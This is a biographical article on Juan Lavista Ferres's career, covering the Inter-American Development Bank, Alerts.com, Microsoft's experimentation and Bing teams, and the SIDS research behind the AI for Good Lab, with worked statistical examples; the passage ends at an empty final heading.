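# Juan Lavista Ferres: a career from Uruguay to Microsoft's chief data scientist

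## Who is Juan Lavista Ferres, and what came before Microsoft?

Juan M. Lavista Ferres is a Uruguayan computer scientist and a corporate vice president and chief data scientist at Microsoft. He also directs the company's AI for Good Lab, which works with outside partners to apply AI to health, humanitarian and environmental problems, and its AI Economy Institute, which studies how AI spreads and how it affects work and the economy.

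Data science is the use of statistics and computing to draw conclusions or make predictions from data. Much of the work is unglamorous. Before analyzing the data, someone has to gather records that an office kept for another purpose, find the gaps and duplicates, and join tables.

Machine learning is one set of tools for that last step. To get a computer to spot damaged houses in aerial photographs, a programmer could try to write rules for what a broken roof looks like, but would struggle to cover every case. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects several thousand photographs in which people have marked the damaged houses, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match theirs. The programmer then tests the program on new photographs, because it may have done little more than memorise the first batch. Data mining, an older term that appears in Lavista Ferres's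 education and later in a team name at Microsoft, means searching large collections of data for patterns, and it overlaps heavily with both.

A program of this kind can predict fairly well which households will be poor next year without showing what would make them less poor. Working out what a policy does takes a different sort of reasoning, which was the subject of Lavista Ferres's first documented job.

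### The degrees, and a problem with the records

Most public information about his life before 2009 comes from short biographies of the kind employers and conference organisers publish. The fullest, from Microsoft, lists a Dutch doctorate, two degrees in computer science from Uruguay's Catholic University, and a graduate degree from Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, where his subject was machine learning and data mining. UNCTAD's *Mr. Juan M. Lavista Ferres*, a speaker's page from a United Nations investment forum, gives the same list in nearly the same words. *Juan M. Lavista Ferres, Ph.D*, a profile on data.org, lists only one Uruguayan degree, which may just be an abridgement. The three texts share whole phrases and probably come from a single original, so the other two do little to corroborate Microsoft's account. None of them gives a year for any degree or mentions a job in Uruguay.

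Zonebourse's *Juan Miguel Lavista*, an entry in a French-language financial database, is the only record that clearly comes from a different source. It concerns the same man, since it lists the same development bank and start-up as Microsoft's biography, and Singularity University's *Juan Miguel Lavista* uses that older form of the name for the head of Microsoft's lab. But Zonebourse lists a bachelor's degree in information systems from the Catholic University of America and a master's in computer science from Johns Hopkins.

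The Johns Hopkins difference is small, since a master's in computer science could well centre on data mining. The difference over the Catholic University matters more, and the database is probably wrong. The Catholic University of America is in Washington, where Lavista Ferres later worked, so anyone who found "Catholic University" next to a Washington employer could easily have picked the wrong institution. Both he and the press also describe him as Uruguayan. *Microsoft inaugura en Uruguay su cuarto laboratorio de IA*, a Monitoreamos report on a laboratory opening in Montevideo, calls him "el uruguayo".

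There are other reasons to use this database for leads but not to overrule other sources. It still lists Lavista Ferres as the current technology chief of his old start-up's company, with no start date, although he has been at Microsoft since 2009. Zonebourse's *Pascal Stolz*, the database's entry on his former chief executive, gives two starting years for one job. It also describes a software company, Gravitate, that another firm bought in 2002 and that apparently sells AI tools to fuel wholesalers today. The entry seems to combine two companies with the same name, much as the two Catholic universities may have been combined.

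### Six years at the Inter-American Development Bank

Before the start-up, Lavista Ferres spent six years in Washington at the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which finances development projects in Latin America and the Caribbean. According to Microsoft, he used data science there to assess how well programmes against poverty and inequality performed. No biography gives dates for the job. If he went straight from the IDB to the start-up, which began in December 2007, he would have joined the bank around the end of 2001. He may also have studied for his Johns Hopkins degree in those years, since Baltimore is about an hour from Washington, but this is a guess.

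Publications from the bank's Office of Evaluation and Oversight in this period give an idea of what such work involves. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Poverty Reduction and the IDB* (2003), which the office sent to the bank's executive directors that November, examined the bank's entire 1997 strategy for reducing poverty. An early chapter discusses what a strategy is and how to evaluate one. Other studies covered a single project. In *Evaluating the Impact on Child Mortality of a Water Supply and Sewerage*, Galdo and Briceño (2005) studied whether new water and sewer pipes in Quito, Ecuador, had reduced child mortality.

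A question like the one about Quito is harder than it looks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a city connects some neighbourhoods to clean water, and over the next five years child deaths there fall from 40 per thousand births to 28. The pipes may not have prevented all 12 of those deaths per thousand, because vaccines or rising incomes may have been reducing deaths everywhere. To measure the effect of the pipes, the evaluator needs the death rate the same neighbourhoods would have had without them, which nobody can observe.

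The usual way round is to find a stand-in. If deaths in similar neighbourhoods without new pipes fell from 38 to 33 over the same years, then a drop of about 5 would probably have happened anyway. The estimate becomes the change in the connected places minus the change in the others:

(40 − 28) − (38 − 33) = 7 deaths prevented per thousand births

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It is convenient because the two groups need not start at the same level, but it assumes that they would have changed in parallel without the pipes. Most arguments about such studies begin with that assumption. If the water company started with districts where incomes were already rising, some of the 7 is due to income. An evaluator can check whether the two groups were moving together in the years before construction, or can pair each connected household with an unconnected one of similar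 size, schooling and income. Neither step removes the doubt entirely, because the households may differ in ways that no survey recorded. The estimate can also be too low, because cleaner water in one district may reduce infections in the next and so improve the comparison group as well.

Using a lottery to decide which neighbourhoods get pipes would deal with most of this, but water companies seldom build that way. An evaluator who starts after the pipes are built has to use an observational study, in which nobody assigned the treatment for research purposes and a correlation may have other causes.

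How much of this Lavista Ferres did personally is unclear. No IDB evaluation that names him has come to light. Zonebourse gives his title at the bank as "Information System Evaluator", which could mean a computing specialist on an evaluation staff, as would fit Microsoft's account, or someone who evaluated the bank's own computer systems, a job with little to do with poverty. "Data science" is almost certainly a later label, since few people used the phrase as the name of an occupation before about 2008. His six years at the bank are not in dispute, and every detailed version of his biography includes the bank, but the account of what he did there comes from him and Microsoft.

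Zonebourse also lists him as founder and chief executive of a firm called TakeOff Media. The entry has no dates, location or line of business, and the firm appears in none of the biographies. It may have been a small venture that he never thought worth listing. Because Zonebourse has a poor record, the claim is only a lead until a company registration or an interview confirms it.

### Alerts.com

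The start-up, Alerts.com, is much better documented because it sought publicity. It began in Bellevue, near Seattle, in December 2007, after buying its web address from IBM, according to VentureBeat (2008). Lavista Ferres was its chief technology officer and Pascal Stolz its chief executive. If Zonebourse is correct, Stolz had earlier worked in marketing for golf companies and at Microsoft.

The web address was a large part of the idea. Rob Monster, an entrepreneur whose fund, Monster Venture Partners, was also in Bellevue, had invested in several companies named with ordinary words, including Healthcare.com and Complaints.com, according to Domain Name Wire, a news site for people who trade web addresses. An everyday word is easy to remember, and some people will type it into a browser just to see what is there, so the company gets some visitors without paying for advertising.

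The service was free and let people choose which alerts they received and how. In June 2008 PR Newswire (2008), which distributes company announcements, joined with Alerts.com to offer one of its first feeds. Users picked keywords, and when a matching press release came out, the service sent the headline, first paragraph or full text by e-mail, or the headline alone by text message. Other alerts covered sports scores, severe weather, birthdays and price drops, and some could arrive as a voice call. "If you want a wake-up alert, it goes to your phone," Stolz told VentureBeat.

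A page like that needs software that repeatedly checks each outside source, compares the result with the last stored copy, works out which users asked to know about that change, and sends each of them a message in the right form while the news, such as a drop in petrol prices, is still useful. This was presumably the chief technology officer's responsibility, though no published account describes what Lavista Ferres himself built.

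The company grew quickly for its size. CBS News' *Get Reminders, Updates, Wake-Up Calls and More from Alerts.com*, a short, friendly review from the test period, reported about a dozen kinds of alert. There were 37 by the formal launch at DEMOfall 08, a showcase for new technology products in September 2008. VentureBeat reported that the company then had seven full-time employees and 15,000 users, and that local petrol prices were among the most popular alerts. At the same event, the company announced MySchoolAlerts, a free system through which schools could send news, reminders and emergency notices to parents and staff. Riedel (2008) reported in *Alerts.com Announces Free Messaging and Emergency Notification System for Schools* that the system would be part of a child-safety programme with the organisation i-Safe and an insurance company.

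Money was tighter. Alerts.com had raised $1.2 million. Gregory Huang, a technology journalist, wrote that Monster's fund led the financing, while VentureBeat reported that $600,000 came from friends and family and the rest from the fund. With that money, the company had to run a free service in competition with Google, Yahoo, MSN and AOL, which all already sent their own alerts. It pitched its service as a single place for every kind of alert. In the month that Lehman Brothers collapsed, the company announced that it planned to raise another $5 million.

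There is no sign that the $5 million ever came. In March 2009 Monster closed the fund, which had made more than 20 investments in under two years. "In retrospect it is clear that I should have gone more slowly", he admitted, in a news story that Bowman (2009) appears to have reposted on a blog. He was starting a new company, Epik, and Stolz was going with him. On Domain Name Wire, a reader who ran a rival business argued that a few hundred thousand dollars spread over some 20 companies was never going to be enough in markets this competitive. A business partner of Monster's replied that the sum had been far larger, and blamed the economy for a shortage of capital. Thin funding and a bad economy could both have hurt Alerts.com. Monster insisted in the same discussion that all of his investments were still operating. That is the last firm news of Alerts.com, and no announcement of a sale or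 a closure has surfaced.

It remains unclear whether Lavista Ferres cofounded Alerts.com or joined it. Microsoft calls him a cofounder, as do the two biographies that resemble Microsoft's. Zonebourse names Monster and Stolz as the founders of Blue Domains LLC, which seems to be the legal company behind the website, and describes Lavista as "joining" Alerts.com from the bank. Singularity University's summary lists him only as "Former CTO". The reports from 2008 quote Stolz as chief executive and co-founder, which means there was at least one other founder, but they don't name one.

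The two accounts can be reconciled fairly easily. Monster was the main outside investor, and a database could well list an investor as a founder and miss an engineer. Start-ups also often give the title of cofounder to a technical chief who arrives in the first weeks, and Lavista Ferres can hardly have joined late, since the company had only seven employees nine months after it started. The claim that he was a cofounder is therefore plausible, but it rests on biographies that he or his employer supplied, whereas his post as chief technology officer is also recorded in the database.

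He moved to Microsoft in 2009, the year the fund closed. None of the accounts gives the month, so it is unclear whether the company was running out of money or still hoped to raise some when he left.

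## What did Lavista Ferres do in Microsoft's experimentation and Bing teams?

Lavista Ferres joined Microsoft in 2009 to work on the Experimentation Platform (ExP), a team that ran randomised controlled experiments on the company's websites. These experiments choose at random who gets the treatment, so the treatment should be the only important difference between the two groups. A website's owner can randomly assign every visitor at almost no cost.

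Ronny Kohavi, who came to Microsoft in 2005, proposed the platform and started the team in March 2006. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reports that a few groups already split their traffic between versions of a page, but most never checked whether the differences were due to chance. They needed to check even with samples in the millions, because a web team may care about a change a hundred times smaller than the two or three points of error a pollster accepts. Some staff thought the check unnecessary, since election surveys manage with a few thousand people. A test on all the traffic needed it too, because the team wants to know how next month's visitors will behave, though others argued that such a test covered the whole population.

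Growth was slow at first. The team ran two experiments in the 2007 fiscal year, eight in 2008 and 44 in 2009.

### How an online experiment works

When someone opens the page, software randomly assigns them to the existing version (the control) or the new one (the treatment). It usually stores the assignment in a cookie, a small file in the browser, so that the visitor keeps getting the same version. Only chance may determine the assignment. If people could opt in to the new page, the test would become an observational study, because those who opted in might be people who click more anyway.

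The team also has to choose a metric, which is often harder than splitting the traffic. On the home page of MSN, Microsoft's news and entertainment site, the advertising staff wanted to add three shopping offers and expected them to bring in tens of thousands of dollars a day. Ad revenue alone would almost certainly have favored the offers, so ExP also estimated the value of lost clicks, using other Microsoft sites' estimates of what a visit was worth and the cost of buying the same visit from a search engine. The experiment ran on 5% of the US home page's users for 12 days. The click rate fell by 0.35%, as did page views per user per day. The lost clicks were worth more than the expected revenue, and Microsoft dropped the idea.

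Faulty equipment can also produce a difference. To catch this, ExP ran "A/A tests", which split users into groups but show everyone the same page. One test on Office Online failed because only the treatment group went through a redirect, and the delay of a few hundred milliseconds reduced page views. In another case, robots clicked on MSN's home page about 100 times a minute for two and a half hours, creating significant differences in parts of the page that nobody had changed.

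Then comes the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group has 100,000 users, and that 5.0% of the control group and 5.2% of the treatment group click. The gap is 0.2 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.050 × 0.950 / 100,000 + 0.052 × 0.948 / 100,000) ≈ 0.00098, or 0.098 points

The gap is about 2.03 standard errors, just above the 1.96 needed to pass the usual 95% test. If the new page made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in fewer than one experiment in 20.

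With 10,000 users in each group, the standard error rises to about 0.31 points, and the same gap is far from statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.8, which is too wide a range to help anyone decide whether to release the page.

Even 100,000 is on the low side. An experiment of that size will miss a real improvement of 0.2 points almost half the time, and detecting it four times out of five takes about 190,000 users per group. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of users needed. A relative change of 0.35%, like the one on MSN's home page, would need more than 600,000 users per group just to reach the threshold if half the visitors click, and about 12 million if only 5% do. Most changes to a search engine are small, so a company with few users can't tell the good ones from the bad.

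A change that passes the test should be released to everyone only if the gain is worth the cost of maintaining the new code. Kohavi and colleagues recommended against releasing a change that doesn't move the metric, because every release has a cost.

### Why not just launch it and watch?

Teams that found random assignment hard to set up often asked whether they could show the old page one week and the new page the next. ExP could answer them with data from MSN Real Estate. In a randomized two-week experiment, the new version's click rate was 2.06% higher than the old one's. Comparing the new version's second week with the old version's first week gave a difference of 11.38%, most of which came from other changes between the two weeks. A larger sample would have reduced random error but not this kind of bias.

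Launching a change and waiting for problems to appear is also slow. When Office Online replaced a yes/no rating with five stars, the number of responses fell by over 80%. Microsoft took eight months to notice, work out the cause and replace the new version, and it would probably have missed a drop of 3%.

Testing matters because people are bad at predicting which ideas will work. At Microsoft, about a third of the tested ideas improved their target metric, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse. Teams may test mainly the ideas they doubt, which would make the record look worse than it is. Kohavi and colleagues acknowledged this bias but thought it was small, since Amazon commonly tested every new feature and still had a success rate below half. A team that launches ten ideas untested will therefore gain little overall, because the harm from the bad ideas will offset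 much of the benefit from the good ones.

Much of ExP's work was persuading colleagues of this. The team taught a monthly one-day class on statistics and experimental design, which more than 500 employees had taken by 2009. It gave away thousands of toy hippos, a reference to "HiPPO", short for "highest-paid person's opinion". It also offered a polo shirt to anyone who could correctly guess the results of six out of eight past experiments. More than 200 people tried, and nobody won. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, below the roughly 2.7 expected from guessing at random among three options per question.

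### Lavista Ferres's part in it

He is the sixth of seven authors on the 2009 paper, which Microsoft picked as one of the top 30 in ThinkWeek, an internal programme for papers addressed to its senior executives. The paper is a better record than the biographies because it dates from the time. It confirms that he belonged to the team but does not show which experiments were his. Many can't have been, since the MSN Real Estate data are from October 2008 and the fiscal year with 44 experiments ended in June 2009. A shorter version for a data-mining workshop lists only Kohavi, Crook and Longbotham. Microsoft states that he designed and ran experiments for various groups in the company, which is plausible for someone in his post, but no published account links him to a particular experiment.

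Lavista Ferres next worked on Bing, the search engine that Microsoft launched in 2009. According to the project's website, ExP Platform, Microsoft merged the ExP team into Bing in 2010 and separated it again in 2014. He may therefore have moved to Bing through a reorganisation rather than by changing jobs, though no biography dates the move. ExP had already worked on Bing shortly before the launch, when it tested a new search box on MSN's home page without using the still-secret name. The result influenced the final design.

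On Bing's Data Mining team, he led a group that worked on machine learning, statistical modelling and large-scale experiments. The group also provided "data services" for Bing, which probably means it prepared search records for other teams.

A search engine needs both modelling and experiments. It records what people type, which links they see and which they click. A program can learn from these records to predict clicks, but people click on the top result partly because it is at the top, so a model can fit the records very well and still produce a worse ranking. To check a new ranking, engineers have to give it to a random group of users and see whether they do better with it.

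*Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (2013) reported that Bing was running hundreds of experiments at once, each with millions of users. Testing that many changes produces false positives. Out of 200 changes that do nothing, about ten will pass the 95% test, and about half of those will look like improvements. In *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, Kohavi (2013) gave the example of a fairly small change that could bring in many millions of dollars. Kevic and colleagues (2017), in a paper listed by ExP Platform, later analyzed 21,220 Bing experiments since 2014. The experimentation process took 42 days on average, and Bing eventually released the code from about a third of the experiments to all users.

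Lavista Ferres is not an author of any of this Bing work, and no source connects him to a particular Bing result. In an older Singularity University biography, which a directory of executive courses still carries, he "worked as part of" the Data Mining team and led a group there. Microsoft now calls him "a pivotal member" of the team, which may well be true, but it gives no new facts to support the stronger description.

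### What he taught in public

His talks give a better idea of his own views. In August 2013 he gave a 20-minute talk, *The importance of experimentation*, at PyCon Canada, a conference for users of the programming language Python. In the abstract, he argued that a data scientist needs more than the popular software tools and that finding out whether an idea works is one of the most important parts of the job. He wanted randomised experiments to test ideas and an organisation that does not treat a failed idea as an error. If two-thirds of ideas fail to help, as they did at Microsoft, a company that punishes failure will mostly teach its staff to stop testing. He took part of the abstract word for word from the 2009 paper, which he credited.

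One of his slides was about night-lights. In 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported in *Nature* that young children who slept with a light on were more likely to become nearsighted. A study from Ohio State University the next year found no such effect. The likely explanation is that nearsighted parents leave lights on more often and also pass on their eyesight. The example suits an audience of programmers because more data on lights and eyesight would not have revealed the mistake without data on the parents. It also shows that such a mistake can be corrected without an experiment. The Ohio State researchers did not assign night-lights at random either, but they took the parents' eyesight into account, which the first study had not done.

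As Principal Data Scientist at Bing, Lavista Ferres also spoke at the Haas School of Business in Berkeley, in a series on how managers use "big data", a loose term for data collections too large for ordinary tools. He gave a lecture, *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Big Data*, subtitled "But were afraid to ask", and an interview, *Juan Migel Lavista, Principal Data Scientist, Microsoft*, with the series' host, Greg La Blanc. Microsoft released both as videos with no written summary of his argument. He later gave an AI Summit talk with a similar title, *All You Wanted to Know About Big Data and AI*, which Microsoft describes as covering common pitfalls, so he probably used the Berkeley lecture to warn about big data as much as to introduce it.

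In 2014 he turned to a subject where experiments are less useful. O'Reilly's published programme for Strata + Hadoop World in New York includes his talk "Using Data Science on Internet Search Behavior as a Proxy for Human Behavior". Search records can show what worries people or what they plan to buy, but studying them is observational research, with all the problems of the night-light example. People who search for a disease may have it, or may have just watched a television programme about it.

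### Customer data, and a journal

After Bing, Lavista Ferres moved to cDnA, Microsoft's customer data and analytics group under John Kahan, whose staff later researched infant deaths. The older Singularity University biography gives his title there as Senior Data Science Director and describes a team that worked across Microsoft's products. It is undated but probably predates 2018, since it does not mention the AI for Good Lab.

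The same text describes him as "working to define the data science discipline within Microsoft", a phrase that recurs in most of his later biographies. This could include deciding what a data scientist must know to be hired, how the job differs from an engineer's, or what evidence a team needs before it claims that a feature works. ExP's monthly class had been doing something similar for experiments, although no source names him as one of its teachers.

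Stanford HAI's *Juan Lavista Ferres*, a profile from the university's institute for human-centred AI, presents his editorship of the Microsoft Journal of Applied Research as a way of "helping to define AI and Data Science within Microsoft". None of the biographies links that phrase to any other concrete activity. An editor has some power to do this, since people who want to publish in a journal learn what its editor will accept. How much he had is hard to judge, because none of the biographies gives the year he took over, the number of papers the journal publishes or the standards he set.

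## How did a volunteer project on infant deaths lead to the AI for Good Lab?

John Kahan, who ran Microsoft's customer data and analytics group, lost a newborn son, Aaron, in 2003. Doctors attributed the death to sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the term for an infant death that remains unexplained after investigation. Lavista Ferres learned of Aaron's death when he asked about a baby's photograph on Kahan's desk. The story frightened him, and when he read about SIDS he found little on how to prevent it. According to Microsoft's *For the love of Aaron*, he thought data scientists could give their skills as well as their time.

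Accounts differ on when this conversation happened. Microsoft says he was a new father when he talked to his boss. Seattle Children's, the hospital whose research institute became the project's partner, dates the conversation to the summer of 2013 and quotes him as saying that he and his wife were still expecting their first baby. If that date is right, he may still have been at Bing, Kahan may not yet have been his boss, and the project took up to three years to start.

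Kahan's own fundraising seems to have prompted the volunteer project. According to *Juan M. Lavista Ferres on the power of AI for good* (Evans, 2024), Kahan was training to climb Kilimanjaro to raise money for SIDS research, and Lavista Ferres wanted to help but didn't want to climb a mountain. *United to Solve SIDS*, a Binghamton University alumni magazine article that draws on separate interviews with the two men, reports that Lavista Ferres and about eight colleagues started looking for data instead. Kahan reached the summit in June 2016 and learned of the project when he came home.

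### The research tool

The volunteers settled on a public file from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US health agency. The file links birth records to the death records of babies who died in their first year. It has about four million rows a year, one for each birth, and some 250 columns, which a 26-page guide explains. It was enormous for medical researchers used to small clinical studies, though Lavista Ferres told Binghamton that it wasn't very big by Microsoft's standards.

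More than a dozen data scientists had volunteered a combined 450-plus hours on nights and weekends by the time Microsoft gave the finished tool to Seattle Children's in 2017. Microsoft's usual match of $25 per volunteer hour provided more than $11,250 for the research institute. Urszula Chajewska, a principal data and applied scientist, coordinated the work. Shirley Ren was one of the volunteers, but neither Microsoft nor the hospital describes what each team member did.

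The tool covered 29 million births from 2004 to 2010 and over 27,000 cases of sudden unexpected infant death (SUID), a category that includes SIDS, accidental suffocation in bed and deaths of unknown cause. Earlier studies had used dozens or perhaps hundreds of cases. Fewer than one baby in a thousand in the CDC file died this way, so a study of 10,000 births would include about nine such deaths. If 9% of the mothers smoked and smoking more than doubled the risk, about two of the nine would be smokers' babies. If smoking had no effect, about one would be, and researchers could not tell those results apart.

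Researchers can work around the rarity of these deaths by starting with babies who died and comparing them with living babies. But a few hundred deaths quickly divide into very small groups when researchers separate mothers who smoked two cigarettes a day from those who smoked five, or deaths in the first week from deaths at three months.

The volunteers' software ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and searched for correlations between SIDS and hundreds of items in the records. It displayed the results in Power BI, a program for making charts, where a researcher could pick a combination of factors, such as birth order and the parents' ages, and look for a pattern. As a check, the team confirmed that the software identified known risk factors, including smoking, without the team specifying them in advance.

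That was a sensible test of whether the software worked, but it gave little evidence about whether any new correlation was real. The tool offered thousands of combinations, so some would look significant by chance, as with Bing's many experiments. The records were also only observational, and Chajewska was careful to say only that some of the correlations might turn out to be causal after further investigation. Such leads can still save lives. The advice to put babies to sleep on their backs also came from observational studies, and SIDS rates fell by half after campaigns spread it.

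The volunteers could work with the file but didn't understand much of what it contained, so they went to Seattle Children's for help. Jan-Marino Ramirez, who directs the institute's Center for Integrative Brain Research, and Daniel Rubens, an anesthesiologist studying a possible link between SIDS and inner-ear damage, reviewed the models and results. Tatiana Anderson, a neuroscientist in Ramirez's center, came to work most closely with the Microsoft team. She told Binghamton that the two teams designed each study, interpreted the results and wrote the papers together. Scientia's *Understanding Sudden Unexpected Infant Death* lists Edwin Mitchell of the University of Auckland in the core group with Lavista Ferres, Ramirez and Anderson.

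### The paper on smoking

Their first paper, with Anderson as lead author, appeared in *Pediatrics* in March 2019. Doctors already knew that smoking in pregnancy was linked to a higher risk of SUID. The team studied how the risk changed with the number of cigarettes, and whether cutting down or quitting lowered it.

The group started with all 20,685,463 US births from 2007 to 2011, which included 19,127 deaths, according to the abstract in OPQIC's *Video Abstract from Pediatrics*. Only 12,417,813 of those births, with 10,737 deaths, had complete information on smoking during pregnancy. The researchers fitted a generalized additive model, a type of regression that can fit curves as well as straight lines. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news site, they adjusted for the baby's sex, birth weight, birth order and delivery method, the length of the pregnancy, the number of prenatal visits,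 the mother's marital status and education, and both parents' age and race or ethnicity.

Babies whose mothers smoked at all during pregnancy were about 2.4 times as likely to die as otherwise similar babies whose mothers didn't. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.44, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.31 to 2.57. An odds ratio compares the odds of death in two groups, and because these deaths are so rare, it is nearly equal to the ratio of risks.

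For mothers who smoked between one and 20 cigarettes a day, 2 Minute Medicine, which summarizes studies for doctors, gives the fitted line:

odds ratio = 1.91 + 0.07 × cigarettes per day

The figure was 1.98 for one cigarette a day, 2.61 for ten and 3.31 for a pack of 20. Above 20 the curve flattened, though the group warned that this might be because it had few cases there. Average smoking over the whole pregnancy predicted risk better than smoking at any particular stage.

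The steady rise is good evidence for a causal effect, since a poison should do more harm at higher doses. It is odder that going from no cigarettes to one adds 0.98 to the odds ratio, as much as the next 14 cigarettes combined. Even a little smoke may do a lot of damage. But mothers who report one cigarette may smoke more than that, and smokers may differ from non-smokers in ways unrelated to the dose.

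Mothers who had cut down by the third trimester had 12% lower odds of losing a baby to SUID than smokers who hadn't, and those who had quit by then had 23% lower odds. More than half of the smokers did neither. The authors acknowledged that these groups differed from the start. Those who quit had smoked less in the first trimester, which could explain some of their lower odds, while those who cut down had smoked more on average, which could hide some of the benefit of cutting down.

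Women who quit smoking before pregnancy still had 1.47 times the odds of women who had not smoked at all. According to the paper, some may have started again after the birth or lived with a partner who smoked. Others may have quit only when they learned they were pregnant and then reported no smoking in the first trimester.

### Where the 800 deaths come from

The most widely reported figure was that smoking during pregnancy accounts for 22% of sudden unexpected infant deaths (SUID) in the United States, or about 800 of some 3,700 a year. Contemporary OB/GYN reports that the researchers' estimate assumes smoking causes the extra deaths.

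The usual arithmetic shows how much depends on this. If smoking multiplies the risk by 2.44 and the whole increase is causal, then without it the deaths among smokers' babies would fall to 1/2.44 of their number, a drop of 59%. For that drop to equal 22% of all SUID, smokers' babies would have to make up about 37% of the deaths:

0.59 × 0.37 ≈ 0.22

Yet only 8.9% of mothers smoked during pregnancy in 2011. If smoking were the only difference between them and other mothers, their babies would make up about 19% of the deaths. The rest of the gap presumably comes from other risks that are more common among smokers, such as being young or poor. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the adjustments for these risks, and anything they missed would affect it. If a better-measured study lowered the odds ratio from 2.44 to 2.0, the same calculation would give about 690 avoidable deaths a year.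 At 1.5, it would give about 460.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed other factors, such as socioeconomic conditions and drinking during pregnancy. Adjusting for birth weight may also have hidden part of the harm, because smoking makes babies smaller. The true number is unlikely to be near zero, given the strong link, the dose response and decades of other evidence against tobacco, but 800 is much less certain than the narrow confidence intervals suggest.

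Another reason for doubt is that smoking data were missing for 40% of the births, probably in large part because some states still used an older birth certificate that didn't record smoking by trimester. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which publishes the journal, wrongly said in a press release that all 20 million births had complete information. The group's totals imply a SUID rate of 1.01 per thousand among the births it had to leave out and 0.86 among those it kept. This difference needn't distort the odds ratio, which compares smokers with non-smokers within the complete records, but it is more of a problem for a national count of avoidable deaths. The records also relied on mothers' own reports of their smoking, and left out smoke from fathers and anyone else in the home.

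Public versions soon omitted the condition about causation. The hospital's 2019 announcement stated that 800 deaths could be prevented if no women smoked during pregnancy. Hospital Management's *Scientists and researchers partner to investigate SIDS causes* (2023) wrongly reported that smoking raises the risk by 22%; the paper's estimate was 144%.

### How Microsoft set up the lab

Lavista Ferres had a new job by the time this paper came out. Microsoft was already running two grant programmes under the name AI for Good. According to Computerworld (2018), AI for Earth, a $50 million programme for environmental work, started in July 2017, and AI for Accessibility, a $25 million programme for people with disabilities, started in May 2018. In September 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, added AI for Humanitarian Action, with $40 million over five years for disaster response, children, refugees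 and human rights.

Smith's announcement, *Using AI to help save lives*, published by Microsoft, is the best record from the time of how the lab began. He wrote that Microsoft was assembling a new team of data scientists and analysts for these efforts, and that Kahan would lead it and report directly to him. The programmes offered outside groups money and technology, and the new team would supply people who knew how to use the technology. In the International Institute for Analytics' *Episode 23*, an interview from the pandemic years, Kahan said he had about 35 data scientists on his staff.

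Smith mentioned neither a lab nor Lavista Ferres. In April 2019, the Seattle Times report *Smoking during pregnancy ups SUID risk* (Blethen, 2019) described him as senior director of data science at the AI for Good research lab and placed the lab within AI for Humanitarian Action. According to a later biography from RegLab, a Stanford research group, the lab works across AI for Earth, Humanitarian Action, Accessibility and Health, which fits Smith's plan better. AI for Health began only in January 2020, with another $40 million and Kahan in charge.

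Microsoft's current biography of Lavista Ferres says that he cofounded the lab in 2018 but doesn't name another founder. Kahan is the obvious candidate, since Smith put him in charge of the new team. Dodhia, the head of the research lab, thanks Kahan and Lavista Ferres among its past and present members in the book *AI for Social Good* (2024). But none of these sources calls Kahan a cofounder, and Smith could also claim some of the credit.

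### Did the SIDS work lead to it?

The strongest version of the claim is in Stanford HAI's biography, which says the SIDS work appeared in *Pediatrics* and that this "initial success set the stage" for the lab's wider work. The dates don't fit that account well, because the first *Pediatrics* paper came out about six months after Smith announced the team, when AI for Earth was already more than a year old. Any success that influenced the decision to form the team must have been the 2017 tool and the partnership with the hospital.

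In his announcement, Smith mentioned SIDS only as one example under children's needs, after human trafficking and facial surgery, and the example concerned a planned genetic database. He modelled the new programme on AI for Earth and AI for Accessibility, and said he chose Kahan because of his 15 years of work on Microsoft's data strategy.

There is better evidence that the project shaped who ran the lab and what it worked on first. Kahan, whose loss had inspired the volunteers, led the lab, and Lavista Ferres, who had recruited them, was one of its senior scientists. They kept the same hospital as a partner. Blethen reported that the new job let Lavista Ferres study SUID full time instead of fitting it around other work. GeekWire reported that at the launch of AI for Health, Kahan cited the SIDS research as his reason for believing that AI and medicine belonged together.

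Lavista Ferres describes the link more cautiously than his biography does. In a 2025 interview with Microsoft, he called SIDS "one of our first AI projects" and said it had reinforced the team's conviction that AI could improve people's lives. He also said it had exposed a shortage, because most AI experts worked in technology and finance while the organisations tackling social problems couldn't afford them. Addressing that shortage is close to the lab's actual purpose, and the volunteers had seen the shortage first-hand at Seattle Children's. Microsoft would probably have built a similar team without them, since it already had two programmes that needed one, but it might well have picked other people to run it.

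### The research since 2019

The group's second *Pediatrics* paper, *Distinct populations of sudden unexpected infant death based on age*, followed in December 2019. It used ten years of data, covering more than 41 million births and 37,000 deaths. Researchers usually treat SUID as a single category, and the group compared babies by age at death to see whether that made sense.

The researchers found that deaths in the first week differed from later ones. Firstborn babies were at greater risk in the first week, while among older babies the risk rose with birth order (Microsoft, 2019). Unmarried mothers aged 15 to 24 had lower rates of the early deaths but higher rates of the later ones. Pooling all the deaths can hide a factor that raises the risk at one age and lowers it at another, so they recommended studying the two groups separately. Aaron, who died within hours of his birth, would belong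 to the early group. The difference gives researchers a good reason to look for a separate biological cause of the early deaths, though it doesn't prove there is one.

Much of the later work has been on genetics. By 2019 the hospital and its partners had tissue samples from 250 children for an infant genome database, and Microsoft was donating the computing. In July 2023 *Hospital Management* reported that the collaboration had grown from ten people at its first summit to more than 140 experts in nine countries. They were working on tests to identify babies at risk, and reported that babies who died within days of birth had a different genetic profile from those who died later. No such test appears to be available to doctors yet.

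Outside researchers have since checked the smoking result. *Maternal smoking behaviour during pregnancy* (Hudson and Muraca, 2026), a study from McMaster University in Canada, used the CDC's linked records for 16.5 million births from 2017 to 2021. 2 Minute Medicine gives the study's adjusted odds ratio as 2.81 for heavy smokers who continued throughout pregnancy, compared with non-smokers. That is in line with the 2019 curve, which was based on births a decade earlier. Because the study relies on the same kind of records, it can't show how much of the extra risk comes from smoking itself.

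## How did the lab and the job grow, and what is the role now?

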